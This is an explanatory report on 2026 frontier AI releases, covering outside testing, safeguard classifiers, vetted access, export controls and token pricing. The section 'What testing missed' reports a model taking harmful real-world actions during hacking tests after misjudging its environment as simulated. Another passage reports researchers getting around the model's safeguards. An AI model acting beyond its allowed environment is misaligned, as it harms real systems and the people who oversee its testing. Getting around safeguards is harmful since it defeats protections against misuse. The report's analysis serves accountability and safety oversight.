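METR could check Anthropic's figures because it had seen much more than an ordinary outside tester. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Under the terms of METR's August review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended much on the removed material.

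This arrangement has already let METR, which read the private version of the August report, tell the public that it thought the public version understated the acceleration. But Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on forecasts for future models, and the November decision rested largely on such expectations. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for this subject in particular, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge whether the decision came at the right time.

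OpenAI announced similar arrangements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Delays matter more here than in most research, because a warning published six months late may be about a model that most customers no longer use.

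### What testing missed

Some failures that became known in 2026 happened during the tests themselves. Labs measure hacking ability by having a model attack practice targets. In several of Anthropic's tests, models took harmful actions outside the simulation. The earliest case was in April 2026, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure and six weeks after Mythos 5 was released.

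In one case, Mythos 5 correctly noted in its written reasoning that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if the environment were real, but wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated. The model behaved badly because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers have long worried that a model might behave well only because it recognises one. The evidence was in Anthropic's own records, so the company could have found it before releasing Mythos 5 if it had looked. Anthropic later cited such incidents when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

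Anthropic also failed for eleven months to notice that its filters against biological weapons were not running on conversations with contractors. The Next Web reported the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively worsened its February rating of itself for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that its filters made a possibly dangerous model safe, but the filters were off for some users. A better test of the model could not have revealed this, because the model was not at fault.

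## Safeguards and restricted access as parts of the product

Anthropic sells the model behind Claude Fable and Claude Mythos even though it believes the model could help someone make a known biological weapon and is better at hacking than all but the best human experts. Most customers get Fable, which passes some requests to a weaker model, and vetted organisations can get Mythos. Anthropic worked out this arrangement between April and November 2026. Its customers put up with blocked work, stored data and nearly three weeks without any access.

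### From fifty organisations to everyone

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Split evenly among about 50 organisations, the full amount would give each $2 million, enough for 16 billion output tokens, so many participants probably paid little or nothing at first.

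By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. A week later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

| Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Main restriction | Price per million input / output tokens |
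|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | For securing important software | $25 / $125 |
| Fable 5, June | Everyone | Most biology and security requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5, June | Glasswing partners | For defensive security work | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2, November | Everyone | Many biology and security requests go to an Opus model | $8 / $40 |
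| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Safeguards adjusted to the customer's field | $8 / $40 |

Anthropic charges the same for Mythos as for Fable, so customers qualify for looser safeguards by passing a vetting process rather than by paying more. A higher price would do little to stop a well-funded attacker, but it would exclude some of the hospitals and volunteer software projects that most need help with security.

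Anthropic also sells Mythos's abilities inside a narrower product. Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers get the results of the model's dangerous skill at finding vulnerabilities without having free use of it.

### What a safeguard classifier does

A safeguard classifier is usually much smaller than the model it guards. It processes the customer's request and the main model's answer, and estimates whether either belongs to a forbidden category. It typically produces a score, and the lab chooses the score at which its software intervenes. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples based on a set of rules about which content to allow and block, which it calls a constitution.

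When that happens with Fable, the software stops Fable from answering, sends the request to an Opus model and tells the user. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic sends flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. The switch is automatic in most of Anthropic's own applications, but API customers have to set it up themselves. An answer from a weaker model is usually much better for the user than a refusal, but a company that has tested its software only with Fable may now be relying on a model it has never tried.

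The classifiers on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic treats distillation as a danger because a model trained this way might be sold without safeguards. Blocking it also protects the company from cheaper competitors, so even a lab with no interest in safety would have a commercial reason to do it.

Anthropic blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around dangerous and ambiguous requests, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. With a wider margin, fewer dangerous requests get through, and a person who finds a small gap in the classifier will probably reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of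 people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology request blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Because a model earns most of its money in about half a year, the company had a strong commercial reason to block too much at first and refine the classifier later. This gave programmers and bankers the model sooner, while the excess blocking mainly affected biologists.

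### The cost in computing and blocked requests

In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, an early version of this technique added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The extra computing would add $237 million to $1 billion of inference spending.

A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), used much less compute by checking in two stages. A light test, based partly on the main model's internal calculations, screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a classifier that needs more compute. For example, if the first test adds 0.5% to the compute for each exchange, and the second adds 50% but runs on only one exchange in a hundred, the total overhead is 0.5% + 0.5%, or 1%. Anthropic reported an overhead of about 1%, with 0.05% of ordinary requests refused.

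Even a classifier that rarely blocks harmless requests can block mostly harmless ones, because dangerous requests are rarer still. If customers send a million requests and 10 are dangerous, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% will block about 500 harmless requests. Even if it also catches all 10 dangerous ones, 98% of the requests it blocks will be harmless. To make half of the blocked requests dangerous, the lab would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.001%. A lab therefore can't treat a single blocked request as good evidence that a customer intends harm.

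Blocking 500 harmless requests to stop 10 dangerous ones can be worthwhile. If each harmless request blocked wastes $5 of somebody's time, the total is $2,500, or $250 for every dangerous request stopped. If only one dangerous request in a million would lead to an attack that does $1 billion of damage, stopping a dangerous request prevents $1,000 of damage on average, four times what it costs. This reasoning is strong for biological weapons, where the damage could be far greater, but weaker for routine security questions that any competitor's model will answer, because blocking those prevents very little.

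The chance of a false positive also grows over a long task. If a coding agent makes 100 requests in a session, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, but the similarity is a coincidence. Anthropic's figure includes requests that it meant to block, and Fable's classifiers cover much more than those in the two papers.

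An average of 5% also doesn't show which users are affected. If 4% of sessions came from biologists and security teams, and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%. A virology laboratory would then in practice have bought the Opus model its sessions fall back to, even though a law firm using the same product would hardly notice the safeguards.

### Refusals in legitimate work

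Biologists are hard to serve because useful and harmful research often begin the same way. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about purifying a toxin gives a classifier little evidence of whether the person asking wants to make a medicine.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Patients could then ask Fable about laboratory results, and students could ask it about cells. But Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

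The September release brought a similar change for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security safeguards. Part of this reduction came from Anthropic now letting Fable look for vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The 60% figure therefore combines the effect of a looser rule, which adds some risk, with that of better classifiers, which can spare harmless requests without reducing safety. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that fixes of this kind could become a standard part of a launch, because a more intelligent model was no longer enough.

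Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 reduced blocked requests by a further 55% in early tests. Anthropic maintains that its safeguards are as strong as before. If this reduction and the earlier one applied to the same kind of request, the number blocked would have fallen by 82% since June. They probably didn't, since the September figure covers only security interruptions in one product.

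Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing their benchmark scores gives a rough idea of how much ability the safeguards take away. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with weaker models completing some of Fable's tasks after its safeguards were triggered. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A general buyer therefore loses little, although coding tests can contain more security work than one might expect.

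Customers can see these fallbacks, but Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that limited its help with developing frontier language models without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After users complained, the company made the safeguard visible and admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Concealment makes a safeguard harder to work around, but it also undermines customers' own tests. An engineer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or the safeguard limited its answer, and may start to doubt its other answers.

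### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so a classifier that checks one conversation at a time may miss it. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic therefore began to store all requests and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases.

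The new rule changed nothing for Pro and Max subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their data for a time, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. It mattered to businesses that had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their data. A bank or hospital may have promised its clients that no supplier will keep their records, and keeping them would break that promise even if the supplier's staff rarely read them. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", and its share filing later discussed data retention as a business risk.

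Anthropic responded in September by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it developed with more than 100 customers. The data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, and software checks it there for signs of misuse. If something needs human review, the customer's own staff do it by default. This removes most of the privacy objection, but it means Anthropic depends on customers to investigate their own employees.

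The system was not ready when Anthropic announced it, and until it is, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. In June the company had presented retention as one reason Fable was safe enough to sell, but by September it was waiving the requirement for some business customers. The classifiers still check those customers' requests as they arrive, and a large company with a contract is less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous account is. Even so, Anthropic gave up part of a safeguard before its replacement was ready, and did so where the safeguard was costing it business.

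### Vetted access

Customers can apply for different safeguards if the usual ones obstruct their work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security teams, who apply for the one that suits their work. Since October, every tier has included the company's most capable models, including Mythos. Anthropic's generally available models still block most security work, and Fable still redirects tasks such as penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its own systems.

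The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Biologists in the programme get Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while the cybersecurity safeguards stay in place. This is sensible, because biologists rarely need help breaking into computer networks.

OpenAI has a similar programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it started in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It let individuals apply by verifying their identity, whereas Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic had chosen. OpenAI's approach reaches the independent researchers who find many software flaws, but an identity check reveals much less about what people intend than about who they are. Anthropic's first approach was safer but favoured large companies.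 Anthropic now takes applications from security teams, so the two approaches have become more alike. OpenAI also has GPT-6 Cyber, a separate security version of its latest generation of models.

Vetting users avoids part of the base-rate problem. A question about exploiting a security flaw is suspicious from a stranger but usually not from a bank's security team, so a lab can set a looser threshold for the team without letting many more dangerous requests through. However, the lab must check applicants, and a stolen account becomes much more valuable to an attacker.

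### The export controls of summer 2026

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order included the company's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, identified the legal basis as the Commerce Department's national security export controls. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

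The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed their own ways to check users' nationality. Without them, a business with staff in several countries might break such an order just by leaving its software running.

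The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method exposed only routine defensive work, that weaker models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. This is the company's account, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. But Anthropic had argued that the model was too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards, so any doubt about them was bound to raise the question of whether the model should be sold.

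Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers faced extra interruptions until the September update. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell it promptly about serious weaknesses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a weakness is, based on how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

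Fable came back on July 1, after about 19 days. Neither of Anthropic's announcements about the suspension gives a figure for the lost sales. The loss was probably modest in that quarter, when Anthropic made its only operating profit of the period. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable in the three days before the suspension, and they could still use Opus 4.8, at half the price per token, according to Fortune (2026). The lost time mattered more, because Fable 5 was the newest version for only 84 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and it was unavailable for more than a fifth of that time.

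The effect on Mythos lasted longer. Before the order, Anthropic had been extending Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries. On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a group of US organisations. Mythos 5.1 came out in September, nine weeks after the controls ended, but was still available only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic was coordinating with the government on access for partners abroad.

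OpenAI faced similar pressure that summer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In April, Anthropic had decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview, but by July a lab planning to sell a similar model also had to consider whether the government would allow it.

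## Setting a price for work of uncertain length and quality

Neither the lab nor the customer knows beforehand how long a model will work on a request or whether the answer will be any good. Labs mostly charge for every token the model reads or writes, so the customer bears both risks. They pay more when the model works longer, and they pay in full even if the attempt fails.

### Reading a price list

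By December 2026, the main labs' price lists had become very similar in structure. The table below shows prices per million tokens for a leading model from each of three labs. Anthropic's prices date from November 9 and OpenAI's from November 17, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) and, for the less prominent charges, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The Google Cloud prices took effect on December 1, when a 50% introductory discount ended.

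| Per million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $8 | $8 | $4 |
| Output, including reasoning | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| Storing input in a cache | $10 for 5 minutes, $16 for an hour | $10 for 30 minutes, $20 for 12 hours | No price listed |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Batch, input / output | $4 / $20 | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| Faster service, input / output | $16 / $80 | $16 / $80 | $7.20 / $36 |

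Output costs more than input because a model can process a long document all at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. All three labs charge exactly five times as much for output as for input, which looks more like a convention than a measurement of any lab's costs.

With caching, the lab's servers store the results of processing a text and reuse them when the customer sends the same text again. This helps agents most, because an agent's software sends the whole record of earlier steps with every new request. On the day Fable 5 came out, Willison used 57.6 million tokens of cached input and only 0.3 million tokens of output. He spent about $83, of which $58 was for cached input, and would have paid $517 more without caching. The same tokens would cost about $32 at Fable 5.2's prices. That is 62% less, although the headline prices fell by only 20%, because Anthropic cut the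 price of cached input from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens. Anyone who runs agents should probably check the cached-input price first.

Customers who can wait pay half price for batch processing. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode that produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. OpenAI offers more options. According to TrustList, it gives a 30% discount to customers who allow it up to two hours to finish and 40% to those who allow eight. It also charges three times the standard price for an "ultrafast" service, rising to six times in March 2027. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore cost from $20 to $120, and up to $240 after the increase.

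All three labs bill a model's intermediate reasoning as output, even though customers usually see only a summary of it. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its benchmark on Gemini 4 Argon, a faster model in the same family as Carbon, it paid $815 for reasoning and $313 for the answers.

Other charges are easy to miss. Anthropic charges 10% more for processing that stays in the United States and $10 per thousand web searches, and the instructions for its browser tool add about 6,600 input tokens to a request. OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% once a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens. The higher price applies to the whole request, so one token over the limit raises the cost of the input from $2.18 to $4.35. Anthropic charges Fable's normal price for up to a million tokens.

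### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Epoch AI found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price per token of models that reach a given benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

Small models kept getting cheaper in 2026. In June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. It cut both prices by 80% at the end of July, and by late September it was selling the next version, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI partly credited the July cut to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rewrote some of its serving software and helped reduce serving costs by 20%. A 20% saving can't cover an 80% price cut, so OpenAI must have had other savings or accepted a lower margin.

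The same happened with more expensive models. On the LifeVal evaluation, OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost, 11 weeks after Astra launched as the company's flagship. OpenAI chose which result to publicise, so the typical saving is probably smaller.

The price of the best model on sale has been much less predictable. Anthropic's best generally available model cost $75 per million output tokens in August 2025, $25 in spring 2026, $50 when Fable 5 came out in June, and $40 after a price cut in November. The writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quotes, observed that customers used to wait for a new model at the same price to "paper over most of your problems". Fable cost so much more that customers started to think about which work needed it.

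Some of the lowest prices are also temporary. Google doubled the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon on December 1 and plans to do the same with Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027. A company that tested and adopted Carbon in November because it was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 now pays the same as it would for Opus.

Customers have responded to cheaper and better models by using far more tokens. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per coding tool. Willison was not surprised, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone knew how popular coding agents would become.

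### Why the price per token misleads

A price per token is useful for comparing two models only if they need about the same number of tokens for the same job, and they often don't. Artificial Analysis publishes what it costs to run its whole benchmark on each model. These are the figures that Willison reported in October 2026, with the prices of the time:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the whole benchmark | Score |
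|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $10 | $2,407 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $5,324 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $8,708 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | $13,129 | 53 |

Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same token prices and the same score, but Fable cost two and a half times as much to run. Claude Sonnet 5.5's token prices were a fifth of Astra's, yet the benchmark cost 36% more to run on it. A paper on reasoning models calls this "the price reversal phenomenon". Most of these runs used each model's highest effort setting, so the gaps may be smaller in everyday use.

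The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and it can affect cost more than the choice of model does. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.6 cents at high effort and 88.7 cents at maximum effort. Its predecessor cost a quarter more per token, but its drawing at maximum effort cost only 63.2 cents. At high effort, Astra's drawing was 37% cheaper than its predecessor's. Each figure comes from a single drawing, and another run could easily produce a different cost.

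Tokens also differ in size between models. Willison counted the tokens in the same documents for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, which divide text differently. The English version of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights went from 2,356 tokens to 3,341, an increase of 42%. The Spanish version grew by 33%, a long Python program by 27%, and the Chinese version by only 1%. Anthropic kept the same standard price per token, so the price of processing the same document rose sharply in English but hardly at all in Chinese.

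The change also affects price comparisons over time. The per-token price of Anthropic's Opus models fell by 73% between Opus 4.1 and Opus 5.5. If the same text now takes 30% more tokens, the price of processing that text fell by about 65%.

CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, calculates that with Fable 5.2, the cost of a finished job at maximum effort roughly doubled even though the token price fell by a fifth. OpenAI has used this increase to promote GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

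### The cost of an accepted result

Even a price per task leaves out the attempts that fail and the time people spend checking the answers. If a buyer keeps trying until an answer is good enough, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the average number of attempts is one divided by that chance. So the expected cost of each accepted result is:

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

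A model that costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds half the time can be more expensive to use than one that costs $1.20 and succeeds 90% of the time. If an employee needs $2 worth of time to check each answer, the first model costs ($0.40 + $2) ÷ 0.5, or $4.80, per accepted result. The second costs ($1.20 + $2) ÷ 0.9, or $3.56, which is about a quarter less, because the employee checks fewer failed answers.

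If checking were free, the cheap model would cost $0.80, against $1.33 for the better one. The two cost the same when a check costs $0.60, the price of 36 seconds of work by someone paid $60 an hour. The cheap model may therefore be the right choice for a programmer whose automatic tests check the work for almost nothing, and the better model for a lawyer who has to read every draft. *Cost-of-Pass*, a 2025 paper that ranks models by the expected cost of a correct answer, uses the same ratio without the checking cost. Leaving out that cost suits benchmarks, which a program can mark, better than it suits most office work.

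The formula understates the cost of a model that always fails at the same tasks. If the cheap model can do half of the tasks every time and the rest never, it is better to try it once on each task and pass its failures to the better model. Even then, using the cheap model first saves money only if its failures are cheap to detect. If the better model still succeeds 90% of the time on the harder half, the average cost with $2 checks is $2.40 + 0.5 × $3.56, or $4.18, compared with $3.56 for the better model alone. With automatic checks at $0.05, the mixed approach costs about $1.14 per result, compared with $1.39 for the better model alone.

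Mistakes that the checker misses add to the cost. If 2% of accepted results contain an error that costs $100 to fix, the average cost of each accepted result rises by $2, which is more than the cost of a whole attempt with the better model.

### What economic theory recommends

Economists have started to work out how a seller of language models should set prices under simplified conditions. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) considers one seller whose many customers differ in what they need done and how much errors would cost them. The seller lets customers choose from a menu, and the best menu consists of two-part tariffs, each with a fixed fee and a price for use.

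The fixed fee exists because a high price per token discourages customers from running useful jobs. If a lab charges $10 per million tokens that cost it $2 to serve, a customer with a job worth $5 per million tokens won't run it, and $3 of value per million tokens is lost. If the lab charges $2 instead, the customer runs the job, and the lab can make its profit from the fee.

*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, a later paper by the same economists, adds the assumption that tokens turn into results in the same way across tasks. A single number can then summarise how much a customer has to gain, however varied their work is, which makes the seller's problem much simpler. The best contract is a "committed-spend" contract, in which the customer pays for a budget and divides it as they like between input, output and other kinds of token. Within the budget, the seller prices each kind of token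 at what it costs to serve.

Anthropic's minimum-spend contracts resemble this, but its customers have been paying far more for tokens than the tokens cost to serve. The prices may still be right, because when chips are scarce, serving one customer uses capacity that another customer or a researcher could have had. The real cost of a token is therefore higher than the cost recorded in Anthropic's accounts.

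The earlier paper's prediction that heavier users pay higher markups fits less well, because Anthropic may give them volume discounts. The likely reason is that a customer who spends $10 million a year can threaten to move to OpenAI, whereas the paper's model has only one seller. The later paper adds competition between a leading private model and a group of open ones, but real labs also compete with other private labs of similar quality.

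OpenAI's long list of speeds fits theory better. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), a single seller faces customers who differ in how much they will pay, how much work they have and how impatient they are. The seller cannot see these differences, but it can offer hardware of different speeds at different prices. Impatient customers then choose the fast tier and patient ones the slow tier, and no customer gains by choosing a tier meant for others. For example, a bank that needs an answer during a phone call would not pick the eight-hour service to save 40%.

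Labs also set the default amount of reasoning, and they earn more when a model reasons for longer. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models this as a game. The lab first chooses a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and the user then accepts the default, changes it or leaves. More reasoning makes the answer more accurate but also slower and more expensive. In the model, the default has no effect if users don't mind changing it, because every user who stays picks the amount that suits them. It matters only when users value not having to choose. Many users surely do leave the settings alone. Tests of two small open-weight models on five mathematics and science benchmarks supported the assumed link between reasoning and accuracy, though large commercial models may behave differently.

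### Checking the count and the model

A customer who pays for reasoning they cannot see has to trust the lab's token count. If a model writes a 500-token answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the output costs 18 cents at Fable 5.2's price. A dishonest seller could report 5,000 tokens of reasoning and charge 22 cents for the same answer. Google shows customers how many reasoning tokens each request used, but they have to trust Google's count too.

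Hiding the reasoning makes overcharging easier, but a seller could overcharge for visible text too. A model can write the same word as one token or as several shorter ones. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) analyses a seller that charges a fixed price per token and knows the true count, while the customer sees only the text. The seller can profit by claiming that the model used more and shorter tokens, and the customer can't prove otherwise. The paper's remedy is to charge by the character, since a customer can count characters and the seller gains nothing by dividing them differently. This would also address a problem that arises even with honest sellers, described in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025), where two customers pay different amounts for identical answers because the model happened to use different tokens.

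Charging by the character would not help customers check what they are billed for hidden reasoning, because they cannot count those characters either. If a lab charged only for the visible answer, it would save money by having the model reason less, and customers would have trouble noticing that too.

Another possibility is an independent auditor. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the auditor send a seller a series of requests and compare the reported token counts with those an honest seller would report on average. Because the output varies, a single odd count proves nothing, so the auditor adds up the evidence until it is strong enough to justify an accusation. None of these papers shows that a major lab has overcharged anyone. Labs with billions of dollars in sales would risk a great deal by overcharging a few cents per request, but their customers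 are trusting that this risk deters them, without checking the counts themselves.

Customers also find it hard to verify which model answered. A seller could save money by using a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the right one, for some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) compared ways to detect this and found that tests based only on the text of the answers are weak, particularly against subtle substitutions. The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens are much better evidence, but sellers often don't reveal them. Hardware that certifies which program it is running could also help, if sellers agreed to install it.

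The text alone is not enough for a buyer to detect that a seller has substituted a weaker model. If the real model succeeds at 90% of the buyer's tasks and the substitute at 85%, the buyer needs about 700 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the seller uses the substitute for one request in five, the average success rate falls by one percentage point, and the buyer needs nearly 15,000 trials each of the real model and the mixed service. The seller might also recognise the test and answer it with the real model.

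This is probably a bigger risk with resellers than with the labs. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether one is running a compressed version. Willison describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into a market, mostly in China, where resellers offer cheap access to labs' models by abusing free trials or using stolen credit cards. Their customers have little reason to trust the token counts or model names they are given.

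### Payment by result

A seller can take on the risk of failure by charging only for successes. Suppose it charges $0.99 for each success and spends $0.40 on every attempt. If half the attempts succeed, it makes an average profit of 9.5 cents per attempt. If 35% succeed, it loses an average of 5.35 cents. It breaks even at a success rate of just over 40%.

The success rate depends partly on which tasks customers send. If half are easy, with a success rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a rate of 20%, the average is 50% and the seller makes money. Suppose customers then notice that easy tasks cost less when they pay per token, and they stop sending half of them. Only a third of the remaining tasks are easy, so the average success rate falls to 40% and the seller makes a small loss, even though its model is as good as before.

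Customer service is the best-known market for this kind of pricing. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched an AI agent called Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. The second condition favors the seller, since some customers leave because they have given up. Zendesk, a competitor, also adopted a price per resolution. Sierra, which builds service agents for large companies, has agreed with each client on what counts as success, such as solving a problem or persuading a customer not to cancel.

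Labs themselves mostly charge for tokens, for good reasons. A support company can see whether a conversation ended without a human taking over, but a lab asked to improve a paragraph or write part of a program usually never finds out whether the answer was useful. If the lab charged only for answers that customers said were useful, they could save money by saying no. The result also depends on the customer's own instructions, data and tools, so the lab would lose revenue when other people made mistakes. And because one attempt can use many times as many tokens as another, a fixed price per success would expose the lab to the financial risk of long attempts as well as unsuccessful ones.

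Google Cloud does offer a very limited kind of payment by result. It charges only for requests that its servers report as successful, which means that an answer arrived, even if it was wrong. Google was willing to absorb the cost of failures while they were small, but Gemini 4 can write up to a million tokens in one answer, which would cost $20 at Carbon's new price. In November 2026, Google began charging for failed requests that run out of time after producing more than 32,000 tokens, as long as the customer can retrieve the tokens it is charged for.

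Sellers can also share the risk with their customers. *How to sell a service with uncertain outcomes* (2025) studies contracts that charge one price up front and another if the buyer chooses to use the result. It finds that the seller needs the second payment to earn as much as possible, but that calculating the most profitable menu of contracts can be extremely hard even with only two types of buyer. A simple version would still help the seller in the earlier example. Charging $0.20 for every attempt and $0.59 for each success would make the same 9.5 cents per attempt at a success rate of 50%. At 35%, the seller would still make about half a cent per attempt instead of losing five cents.

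Companies such as Intercom buy tokens from a lab and sell resolved conversations to customers, as Intercom did after moving Fin to Anthropic's Claude in 2024. A business like this loses money when the model fails more often than expected, but it benefits when tokens get cheaper. If the cost of an attempt fell from $0.40 to $0.20, the seller in the example would break even at a success rate of about 20%.

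## Plans, usage limits and product forms

Most people who use Claude never see a price per token, because they pay a monthly fee for a chat app, their employer pays for their access, or they use another company's software and may not know which model runs it. The model can be the same in each case, but the software around it differs. Who controls the model, who can read the conversations and who makes money from them also vary.

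### One model, five products

A request to a model usually includes text that the user never sees, such as instructions on how to behave and a list of tools the model may use. Programmers call the software that supplies this text and carries out the model's actions a harness. Anthropic sells Claude in five main forms:

| Form | Who writes the instructions and chooses the tools | Who can see the conversations | Who earns the margin |
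|---|---|---|---|
| API | The customer's programmers | The customer and Anthropic | Anthropic on the tokens, the customer on its own product |
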